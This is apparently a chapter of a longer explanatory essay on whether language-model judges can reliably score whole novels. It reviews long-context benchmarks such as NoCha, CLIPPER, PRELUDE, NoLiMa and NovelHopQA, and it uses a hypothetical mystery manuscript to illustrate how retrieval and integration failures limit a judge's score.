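*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selects 512 entries for each token in 21 layers and compresses the text 128 to 1 in another 20. That compression would turn the editor's mystery into about 940 entries, each a blend of roughly a hundred words.

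The indexer has to score an entry before the model can leave it out, so leaving an entry out is different from ignoring it. The model also selects again for each new token, so it can select entries from chapter 3 when it writes about the burnt letter and from chapter 28 when it writes about the solution. An entry that one layer omits can still contribute through the heavily compressed layers, or through later tokens that have already incorporated its information.

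Information can still be lost, because an unselected entry gets a weight of exactly zero for that token in that layer, whereas ordinary attention would give it at least a tiny weight. Heavy compression may also blur the exact wording of a clue. The question "What did the housekeeper burn?" gives the indexer something specific to match, but a request for an overall score does not refer to any particular chapter. A model that finds the passage about the letter when asked might therefore not select it while producing the score.

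Some efficient designs compress the text instead of selecting parts of it. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, keep a running memory of fixed size. If the question comes after the book, these layers compress the book before the model reaches the question, so the question can't affect what they keep. The other 24 layers can still attend across the whole text.

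A model may still use the middle of a long input even when it performs worse on material there. If the middle contains the answer, deleting it makes a correct response impossible. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises people who conclude from the dip in performance that the middle is the right part to delete.

### A judge with a buried source

The tests so far asked models to answer questions, but Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a model as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find errors in answers that other models had written from a few retrieved passages. Human annotators had already marked the errors, so the researchers could measure *recall*, the share of marked errors that the judge found.

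Recall was 61% when the judge was given only the answer and 92% when it was also given the passages. When the researchers placed those passages among 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents, recall fell by 2 to 5 points, a small loss compared with the 31 points the passages had added.

This is promising for a judge that checks specific claims, because each claim specifies what to look for. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Scoring a whole novel can't be narrowed to a few sentences in this way, because the judge also has to assess the other twenty-nine chapters.

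Length may also be harder for a judge to handle than a few stray documents. When the same judge checked summaries of long documents, having the source raised its accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, with correct and faulty summaries weighted equally. The researchers suspect that the judge could not use a source that long.

### The order of two candidates

In research on model judges, "position bias" also means *order bias*, in which a judge comparing two texts favours the first or the second regardless of quality. Veseli and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found a preference for early items in lists of candidate answers, and that in some models this preference grew as the input got longer.

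Suppose the editor asks a judge to choose between the mystery and a rival manuscript. The judge picks the mystery in 70% of runs when it comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is a fairer estimate of the judge's preference, and the 20-point gap measures the order effect. A judge that scores one book at a time can't have this bias, so evidence of it doesn't show whether the judge neglects chapter 15.

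Swapping the order of the books doesn't remove position sensitivity within them. If both novels are the same length and share one input, the ending of the first is almost exactly in the middle. A judge that takes in less from the middle of its input might miss the solution of whichever mystery comes first. Swapping makes the comparison fairer by moving the problem to the other book, but the judge still doesn't take in both endings properly in either order.

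### From a retrieval curve to a score

Poor retrieval from part of a book limits what a judge's score can reflect. If the judge misses a third of the facts in chapters 12 to 18, it will often fail to notice that a murdered character has reappeared alive, so it can't reliably deduct points for the error. Those chapters may still affect the score through their style or pace, which a judge can pick up without finding any particular sentence.

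A judge is also more likely to miss something when a plot point depends on several passages. If it finds each of five clues 99% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all five 95% of the time. At 80% per clue, it finds all five only 33% of the time. Real clues may be harder to find than planted facts, especially when they share no words with the question.

Flat retrieval accuracy across positions is evidence that a model can access passages throughout a book, but it doesn't show that the model's score depends on them. A retrieval question directs the model to a passage, while a request for a score leaves it to identify which details matter, such as the breakfast in chapter 15.

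The curve also doesn't show how much each chapter should count. Liu and colleagues point out that people remember the first and last items in a list best. Readers may likewise give extra weight to a book's opening and ending. This can be reasonable in a mystery, where a botched solution harms the book more than a dull middle chapter does. A judge that gives the ending extra weight is therefore not necessarily neglecting the middle.

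## Checking true and false claims about whole novels

The third premise of the argument for one-pass scores requires a judge to combine passages from a novel, and a judge that can find any passage may still fail to do this. Researchers test this ability by giving a model a whole novel and a statement about its story, and asking whether the statement is true. The most informative statements are *global claims*, which a reader can check only with evidence from many parts of the book.

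*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". It contains 1,001 *claim pairs*, each with a true and a false statement about the same book that differ in only a few words.

### How readers wrote the claims

The researchers recruited 18 freelancers and five volunteers and asked which recent books they had already read, to avoid paying anyone to read a novel. The set has 67 books, nearly all novels or story collections, averaging 127,000 tokens with a maximum of 336,000. All but four came out in 2023 or 2024, so that models would have to use the text and not what they had learned about famous books in training.

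Each pair consists of a true statement about an event or character and a false counterpart, so anyone who accepts one has to reject the other. A reader usually wrote the true statement first, then the false one, but in about 30% of pairs a model drafted one claim and the reader wrote its counterpart. Readers produced six to ten pairs an hour and found it much harder to think of good ones after the first 10 or 15 for a book.

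Other people who had read the same books then labelled 152 of the claims and agreed with the original label on 148. Those claims formed 76 pairs, so the readers matched both labels in at least 72 pairs, or 95%.

For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed as evidence. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs, and a longer continuous passage for 40%. The remaining 48% were global claims.

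Each model received the whole book and one claim. It had to explain its reasoning in a paragraph or less, then answer true or false. The instructions were to answer "true" only if every part of the claim was true.

### The *Tainted Cup* pair

One of NoCha's published pairs is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. Nusis, who has the skills of an "Apoth", examines a "reagents key" from Rona's wooden chest. The true claim is that Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens, despite those skills, and the false claim is that the skills enable Nusis to work it out.

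Nusis fails because the object is the cure for a poison called dappleglass, not a key, so there is no portal to identify. To check either claim, a model has to establish where the object came from, what Nusis tried to do with it and whether the attempt succeeded. To explain the answer, it also has to know what the object really is.

One model in the study answered "false" to both claims. It rejected the true claim on the incorrect grounds that the key did not come from Rona's chest. The false claim mentions the chest in the same words, but there the model did not mark that detail as wrong. Tested on the false claim alone, the model would have appeared to understand this part of the plot. Under *pair scoring*, a model gets credit only when it labels both claims correctly, so this one got none.

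### What a pair score measures

Suppose a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability p, independently for each claim. It gets a pair right if it answers "true" to the true claim and "false" to the false one:

P(both right) = p × (1 − p)

A model that guesses independently on each claim gets at most 25% of pairs right on average, which happens when it answers "true" half the time. It gets fewer right if it favours one answer. A model that always answers "true" gets half of all single claims right but no pairs.

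The same model gets both claims wrong with probability (1 − p) × p, which is identical. A model with no information should therefore get about as many pairs entirely wrong as entirely right, whichever answer it favours. Karpinska and colleagues report how many true claims, false claims and pairs each model labelled correctly, and the other outcomes follow by subtraction:

| Model | Both right | Only the true claim right | Only the false claim right | Both wrong |
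|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 14.3% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Command R | 22.5% | 51.9% | 21.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-10M | 7.5% | 70.0% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

(The last two rows use a simpler prompt that asked for no explanation.)

GPT-4o got both claims wrong in only 2.4% of pairs, so luck probably contributed little to its 55.8% score. In nearly all the pairs it failed, it gave the same answer to two contradictory claims, as in the *Tainted Cup* case. Claude 3 Opus tended to accept both claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to reject both.

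Command R scored below 25%, but it got both claims right in six times as many pairs as it got both wrong. Its answers evidently reflected some information about which claims were true, either from the book or because true claims sounded more plausible. Gemma-10M's answers show no sign of such information.

### The 2024 results

GPT-4o scored highest of the eleven models in the original study, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1%. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored above 25%. The models were scored on different sets of pairs, because GPT-4o could take only books that fitted into 128,000 tokens and the Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models answered, GPT-4o still led, with 58.2%.

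GPT-4 Turbo scored only 40.2% on checking claims about whole novels, although an earlier version had always found a sentence planted in 128,000 tokens of text. A model's ability to find planted sentences is evidently a poor predictor of its ability to check claims about a story.

The next table compares accuracy by the evidence each pair requires. The middle column combines results from the six closed models, which each received the full book. The last column shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it received only 50 excerpts, chosen by a standard search method that looks for words shared with the claim.

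| Evidence needed | Closed models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Several parts of the book | 41.6% | 41.4% |

Models did worse when they had to combine more of the book, as one would expect if doing so is difficult. But the first row represents only 15 pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The models also failed on 40% of attempts when a sentence or two from the book was enough to check the claim. Much of their difficulty therefore did not come from having to combine distant chapters.

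The excerpts averaged 17% of a book. Given these excerpts, GPT-4o got 49.7% of all pairs right, more than any other model got with the full text. A model can therefore get a respectable score on NoCha without reading most of the book. For example, a claim about Nusis, Rona and a wooden chest contains words that can be used to find the relevant pages.

The closed models' accuracy also varied by genre. They got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world, but have to learn an invented world from the text. Speculative books were also the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average, but length can't be the whole explanation because models did better on historical books than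 on contemporary ones, which were shorter. The difficulty of the claims may also have differed between genres.

To control for the difficulty of the claims, one comparison on four story collections tested models on the same claims with either the whole collection or only the relevant story. Including the irrelevant stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by as much as 44.5 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but still substantial drops, while the Gemini models' accuracy stayed fairly steady.

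### Right answers with wrong explanations

Three of the researchers examined explanations that models gave for correct answers about books these researchers had read. Of 293 explanations, 95 (32%) contained errors. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest error rate at 17%, followed by GPT-4o at 22%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest at 66%.

One claim about Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* was that the narrator, Ernest, gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly answered "false" but cited the wrong evidence, a bloodied handprint and a dripping murder weapon in the prologue. Ernest mentions those as things that mystery prologues typically contain, and the victim is poisoned. The real hint is his remark that the inspiration for the book came from a drink with the victim.

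GPT-4o found a passage about murder near the start of the book and took it literally. A judge that made the same mistake could correctly praise the novel's foreshadowing without recognising the clue. Pair scoring makes such accidentally correct answers less likely, but a model can still misread the book and happen to label both claims correctly.

### Later models

These results are for models from mid-2024. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview had since taken the lead on NoCha with 67.4%, almost 12 points above GPT-4o's original score. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Karpinska and colleagues have continued to add books and claims, with more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text.

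In August 2025, *PRELUDE* described the public part of NoCha as "largely conquered" by language models. That part covers only four classic novels that models know from training, including *Little Women* and *The Great Gatsby*. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that models could check claims about an unpublished manuscript.

Other tests also show large improvements. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 got 100% on questions about stories of 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. According to Epoch AI, that test has 36 questions about 30 stories and requires a model to follow the order of events and what characters know. With 36 questions, a model could get a perfect score and still have a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

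Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Too Long, Didn't Model*. They asked seven leading models to report a novel's plot, the make-up of its world and how much time passes. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. The tasks may partly explain the difference, because a model can answer a question about one character from a few scenes but must follow the whole story to work out how much time passes.

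Judging nearly identical claims is no longer difficult in itself. *SciClaimEval* (2026) used pair scoring for claims about tables and figures in scientific papers, and found consistently lower scores than when claims were scored one by one. However, *SciTrue* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98.15% of pairs right on that test in August 2026. The evidence for each claim was far shorter than a novel.

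*Narrative World Model* (2026) tested models on 176 questions about long fiction. Given the right chapters, Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one. Gemini's result is more convincing because Opus 4.8 had helped vet the benchmark. When automatic systems selected the evidence instead, Gemini's accuracy was 84% with the best system and 18% with a basic search.

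GPT-4o's score of 55.8% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. They can now reason almost perfectly about a story when given the relevant chapters, but a one-pass judge has to find those chapters itself among thirty or more.

### Claims generated by a model

Human-written claims cost about $1.70 each, so Pham and colleagues looked for a way to generate thousands automatically. They began by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an entire novel and asking for true and false claims. Of 52 claims they checked, only 27% had no faults. The most common fault was an explanation that cited the wrong chapters.

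Their alternative, CLIPPER, shortens the book first:

1. Claude outlines each chapter, listing its characters and five to seven major events. GPT-4o writes a summary of the whole book. A novel of 90,000 tokens yields about 8,700 tokens of outlines and a summary of about 600.
2. For a *chapter-level* claim, Claude receives the summary and one chapter's outline. It picks two or three events and writes a true claim and a false variant.
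3. For a *book-level* claim, it picks two or three events from at least two chapters and combines them.
4. Claude removes duplicates, which eliminates 59% of the claims, and GPT-4o removes those that the outlines don't support, another 2%.

Of 66 claims made this way, 83% had no faults, and each claim cost about five cents. In both claims of one book-level pair, from a space adventure, Costigan rescues Clio twice. The second rescue happens in a Nevian city in the true claim and in a Triplanetary city in the false one. To label both claims correctly, a model has to distinguish the two rescues and identify where each took place.

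Pham and colleagues trained small open-weight models on 16,000 such claims, along with the full books and written reasoning that cited chapters. On pairs from 53 books not used in training, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 76.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.0% to 73.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on NoCha rose much less, from 16.5% to 32.2% for Llama and from 24.1% to 32.4% for Qwen.

The researchers attribute the gap to the kinds of detail involved. CLIPPER can only use events important enough to appear in an outline, while a person who has read the book can write a claim about something an outline would leave out. In the editor's mystery, the outline of chapter 3 would probably include the burnt letter but might omit whether the housekeeper opened it first, which the solution depends on. A model could therefore do well on claims taken from summaries and still miss a small detail that is essential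 to the plot.

Training only on chapter-level claims also worked modestly better than training only on book-level ones, by about four points, even when the test claims were book-level. Pham and colleagues suspect that models this small can't learn much from the harder examples, so the result may not hold for the larger models that people use as judges. Still, it shows that training on chapter-level claims can improve a model's performance on book-level ones, perhaps because the model gets better at finding the right chapter.

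### Checking an invented backstory

NoCha and CLIPPER use claims about things that happen in the book, whereas the task in *PRELUDE* is to judge whether an invented backstory fits it. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote 795 backstories for 40 characters in 13 books. Four people who had read the books several times labelled the backstories, taking about ten minutes on each. They found 361 contradictions, and in 94 of these a single detail was enough to show the contradiction. One backstory has Eustace Scrubb, from *The Chronicles of Narnia*, born in London, but the annotators found that the novel gives Cambridge instead.

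The other 267 contradictions depend on the book more broadly. In one backstory for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the prisoner Faria secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. No sentence in the novel contradicts this. The annotators rejected the backstory because Faria never shows any such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. A reader has to consider everything Faria does to notice what is missing, which is hard to do by searching for a passage.

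Checking claims about a whole novel resembles part of a judge's work. If an editor asks whether a housekeeper's sudden knowledge of poisons in chapter 28 is believable, the judge has to check whether anything in the previous 27 chapters prepares for it.

Three people labelled 100 of the backstories for comparison with the models. Each answer could be right for the wrong reason, so the researchers checked the reasoning of the stronger systems too:

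| Who answered | Material | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Had read the books | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No text | 68.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 66.3% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 66.0% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web search | 63% | 51% |

(For the Gemini and DeepSeek models, the third column is an average over three runs, and the last comes from the most accurate run.)

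Each backstory needs a single yes-or-no answer, so a model is more likely to be right by luck than in NoCha. A model that had valid reasons for 43% of its answers and guessed the rest at random would get about 71% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower than that, and the other three systems also scored lower than the same calculation gives for them.

None of these systems had the whole novel in its input. The excerpts were about 20,000 tokens long, and the models given no text could use only what they had retained from training. The 13-point gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore between people who knew the books well and a model without the text, so it is little evidence of how well models read a novel in one pass. *SagaScale* (2026) tests models on questions about full-length novels with the whole book, with retrieved excerpts, and with no text.

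The excerpts also made most models more likely to report a contradiction. Some of the additional contradictions they reported were minor or debatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with excerpts than without them.

### From checking claims to judging books

Suppose the editor writes a pair of claims about the mystery to test a judge. The true claim is that the housekeeper knew the heir's name before burning the letter, and the false one is that the housekeeper burned it without learning the name. The evidence is in chapters 3 and 28.

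If the judge gets the pair wrong, the editor should read its explanation, because models reject true claims for different reasons. If the explanation shows that the judge failed to connect the two chapters even with a direct question to guide it, a score from the same judge is unlikely to reflect that connection.

In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily Sparrow is pregnant in 1966 and either of two men could be the father. Much later, one of them, John, tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Annie's mother was Emily's baby, so John was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected a claim that the child was John's, on the grounds that the text never establishes who the father was. It had either missed the conversation with Annie or failed to connect it with the pregnancy. Asking it separately what John tells Annie would show which of these errors it made.

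Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different kind of mistake about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*. It had the relevant facts but applied too strict a standard. The claim described a ghost named Clover as benevolent. The model correctly explained that Clover helps the heroine and plays music, but rejected the claim because the book never explicitly calls the ghost entirely benevolent. Counting this as a failure to integrate information would underestimate how much the model had drawn from the book.

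A wrong answer about one connection also doesn't make the overall score wrong. Several of the human errors in *PRELUDE* came from tiredness or faulty memory, and those readers could still have a sound opinion of the book. Repeated failures on claims that matter to the plot are a much stronger reason to distrust a judge's plot score than a single failure on a minor claim.

If the judge gets the pair of claims right, it can connect the letter with the solution when a claim identifies the relationship to check. A request for a score doesn't identify any relationships, so the judge would have to find them itself. If each of the mystery's thirty chapters has six major events, the book has 180 events and 16,110 possible pairs of events. Most of these pairs are unrelated, and a good reader never considers them. NoCha measures whether a model can check a connection that a reader has already picked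 out, not whether the model would have picked out the same one.

The judge also has to decide how much a connection should affect the rating. A claim about a book can be checked against its text, but the text doesn't determine whether an unexplained motive should lower a mystery's rating by a tenth of a star or a whole star.

Claim pairs are still a quick first check on a judge. At the pace of NoCha's readers, an editor who knows the manuscript could write 15 pairs in about two hours. If the book is unpublished, nobody could have trained a model on it. At least half the pairs should connect distant chapters, and some should depend on details too small for a chapter outline. If a judge fails most of these pairs, the editor has little reason to trust its assessment of the plot.

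The editor should put each claim in a separate request and ask for the score in another. Otherwise the judge's input will include the claim about the letter when it scores the book, and it may take the letter into account only because the editor mentioned it.

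## Combining information spread across a book

A model can identify what the housekeeper burned from one sentence of the editor's mystery. But to work out who could have known the heir's name, it has to find every scene in which someone might have learned it. If it misses one, it may answer wrongly even if it understands all the others.

### Finding a passage without shared words

A question such as "What did the housekeeper burn?" usually shares words with the passage that answers it. Attention can easily pick out that passage, because a word's query tends to match the key of the same word elsewhere. The model can then find the sentence and answer "a letter" without having followed the story. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model read the book, since an ordinary word search would have found the same line.

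In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the planted sentence. In one item, the planted sentence states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is who has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

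The researchers inserted such sentences into text made from short pieces of ten books, after deleting anything that might suggest a wrong answer. They used 58 pairings of question and sentence, 26 positions and five versions of the text, which gave 7,540 tests per model at each length. A model's base score is its best accuracy on texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens.

Of 13 models, mostly from 2024, 11 scored less than half their base score at 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the editor's mystery. Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* repository has since added newer models, including the last three in this table:

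| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 61.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

In a further experiment at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 98.5% of questions that repeated the planted sentence's own keyword, 56.2% of questions like the Dresden one, and 25.9% of questions like the Saxony one. When the researchers asked the last two sets again with four characters' names as possible answers, accuracy rose to 93.1% and 87.2%. Lucky guesses explain little of this increase, because even if the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have to know about 83% of the Saxony answers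 to score 87.2%. The model could evidently connect the opera house with Saxony, but it needed a word from the planted sentence to find that sentence.

Shared words can also mislead a model. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. A mystery contains many such sentences. For example, if several characters write letters, a judge looking for the letter that matters may pick the wrong one.

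Writing out its reasoning helps a model only partly. On the ten hardest items, Adobe Research reports that OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% on short texts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. The older o1 fell to 31.1%. These results run only to July 2025. The newer generation of reasoning models did better than the older one, but still lost more than 40 percentage points at a length well short of a novel.

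### Linking several facts

A plot point can depend on more than one passage, and Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *NovelHopQA*, varied how many. They generated 4,000 questions about 83 public-domain novels in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini suggests characters, places and objects central to the novel. The researchers keep those that appear at least 50 times.
2. GPT-4o writes a question about one paragraph that contains one of these keywords.
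3. For each further link, the procedure chooses a related keyword and adds a paragraph containing both words. GPT-4o then rewrites the question so that it draws on all the paragraphs.

Six models answered the questions from continuous excerpts of the novels, and GPT-4.1 graded them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. Their average accuracy was as follows:

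| Linked facts | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.7% |

Going from one fact to four lowered scores by 11 or 12 points at every length, while doubling the length lowered them by about 5. The strongest models followed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.3% with one fact in 64,000 tokens and 78.6% with four facts in 128,000.

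The models reasoned well when given only the relevant paragraphs, averaging 94.1% on one-fact questions and 93.1% on four-fact questions. Gupta and colleagues then discarded every question that any of the six models had missed in this test. All six had therefore answered every remaining question correctly without the surrounding novel, so adding it must have caused most of the errors in the table. Typical failures included missing the final link and losing track of the reasoning over long distances.

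Accuracy drops less than it would if the model missed each fact independently. In that case, a model that gets each fact right 82% of the time would get all four right 45% of the time, but the measured figure was 70%. One likely reason is that all the paragraphs behind a question contain the same keyword, so a model that finds one can find the others by matching words. Some questions may also need fewer paragraphs than intended, though student reviewers judged that about 95% needed exactly the intended number of steps. Clues in a real mystery often share no keyword, so a model may miss more of them.

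An editor can use the same design by asking the judge who knew the heir's name, first giving it only chapters 3 and 28 and then the whole book. If the judge answers correctly with the two chapters but incorrectly with all thirty, the rest of the novel is interfering with its answer. If it is wrong both times, either it can't make the inference or the chapters don't make the answer clear enough.

### Keeping track of a whole story

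Both of those tests point the model towards one thread of the text, whereas Hamilton and colleagues asked for an account of the whole book. They tested seven models released in early 2025 on forty public-domain novels, ten in each of four length bands. Each model had to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

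Labelling forty novels by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers compared each model's answer from the full novel with one assembled from its answers on individual chapters. Chapters averaged about 3,700 tokens, short enough for any of the models to handle comfortably. To assemble the chapter answers, the researchers joined the summaries, took the last location recorded for each character, and added up the times. A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely the two answers match.

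| Model | Summary, 32,000–64,000 tokens | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 | Locations, 32,000–64,000 tokens | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
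| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | – | 0.19 | 0.11 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 0.16 | – | 0.25 | 0.01 | – |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.73 | 0.62 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

(A dash means that the novels were too long for the model. Random pairs of answers score 0.24 to 0.29 for summaries and about 0 for locations.)

The conclusion that no model stayed stable beyond 64,000 tokens holds for locations but not for summaries, where GPT-4.1 did equally well at all lengths. Every model's location score fell between the second and third length bands, by 30% for Llama 4 Scout and almost to zero for Gemma 3. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because a model summarizing a book in one sentence per chapter can write each sentence separately. To say where a character ends up, it has to find the last of perhaps a hundred mentions and disregard the earlier ones.

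The estimates of elapsed time are weak evidence that a model read the novel, because models given only the title and author did about as well as models given the full text. On the summaries, models without the text lost only about a third of their score, presumably because they remembered some of these old books from training.

The scoring also has a weakness, because it measures consistency and can penalise a model for integrating information well. Suppose chapters 10 and 11 of the mystery recount the same night from two points of view. Adding up the chapters counts the night twice, so a model that notices the overlap gives a better estimate but loses points. Location scores were low (0.10 to 0.25) even for novels under 32,000 tokens, which suggests that length was only part of the problem. None of the seven models reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers switched that feature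 off in Qwen 3 to keep the comparison fair.

### Main themes and small details

A model may also capture the outline of a chapter but lose the details. Lee, Deng and colleagues measured this with a test called HAMLET in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025). They divided 16 novels, mostly published after January 2025, into 4,000-token sections. GPT-4o then sorted the facts in each section into main themes, supporting points and details.

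One section comes from a novel about a ghostwriter, Alix. Its main theme is that Alix feels torn about writing Sebastian's memoir because of a secret about a man named Tyler. A supporting point is that she doubts the secret can stay hidden. One detail is that two other characters, River and Julie, also know it.

Six models from 2024 received a whole book and a question about one section, and wrote a summary in reply. They were two versions each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Recall is the share of the section's facts that the reply included:

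| Level | Questions about meaning | Questions about events |
|---|---|---|
| Main themes | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

Recall was lowest for details, and it also dipped most sharply for them in the middle. Some of the gap must come from choices about what to include, since the question doesn't specify which details to give, and a person answering it might also leave out River and Julie. But longer replies did not have higher recall, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained to reason recalled 5 to 9 percentage points less at each level than the ordinary version, although its statements were more accurate.

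Each HAMLET question concerns a single section, so it doesn't test whether a model can connect distant chapters. It is still relevant because a clue is usually a small detail when it first appears. A model that retains only the theme of chapter 3, such as a household full of secrets, has no specific detail to connect with the solution to the mystery.

### Results from 2026

Most of the models in these four tests are at least a generation old. Newer results are better, but models still score higher on finding information than on combining it. *LongBench Pro* (2026) reports average scores above 80 for finding information in long inputs and for putting it in order, but 57.7 for combining scattered information. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that as inputs grew, the ability to combine information declined faster than anything else it measured. Qwen3 Coder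 480B's accuracy on questions that require combining information fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000.

*SagaScale* found that most models got worse at answering questions about full-length novels as the input grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. In *MINTEval* (2026), which includes long histories of edits to Wikipedia pages and software, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best when given the full history, beating systems that searched for relevant parts or kept condensed notes, both at recalling one item and at combining several. Giving a model the entire text can therefore be better than selecting parts for it, even when the model combines information imperfectly.

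The cleanest comparison for 2026 models is in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026), which tested models on lists of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens. Each list contained exactly one run of five consecutive strings in alphabetical order, and none longer. One task was to find a run of five, and the other was to find the longest run without being told its length. Both tasks have the same answer, but the model can stop at the run of five in the first task, whereas the second requires it to check the rest of the list for a longer one.

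| Model, high reasoning effort | Finds a run of five | Finds the longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% |

Jain and Velingker also added eight decoys, each a run of five strings with two neighbouring ones swapped. No model found the true run more than 2% of the time when the decoys were scattered through the list. The models could tell the decoys from the true run when they were side by side, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it 98% of the time, GPT-5.4 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%.

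Many failures occurred because a model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the run of five 92% of the time. It also improved on the harder tasks, but still scored lower on them than on the simple one. Checking random strings for alphabetical order also takes far more work than anything a novel requires. The developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence that the gap exists than of its current size. They also suggest that an editor should let a judge write long working notes before it scores a book.

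### Which judgements depend on integration

Judging whether an early clue pays off depends most on combining information from distant chapters. The judge might have to connect a letter in chapter 3 with a scene in chapter 28 where the detective says "you knew about the nephew all along" and never mentions the letter. The two chapters may share few words, and the clue seemed minor when it appeared. Models did worst under these conditions in NoLiMa and HAMLET, and neither test required them to notice the connection without a question.

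Judging character change takes more passages but less precision. A judge can see that the housekeeper has changed by comparing chapter 1 with chapter 30, but whether the change is believable depends on what happens in between. A timid housekeeper who confronts the murderer in chapter 29 is convincing if she has already stood up to the butler in chapter 9 and lied to the police in chapter 17. A judge that misses those scenes will call the change abrupt.

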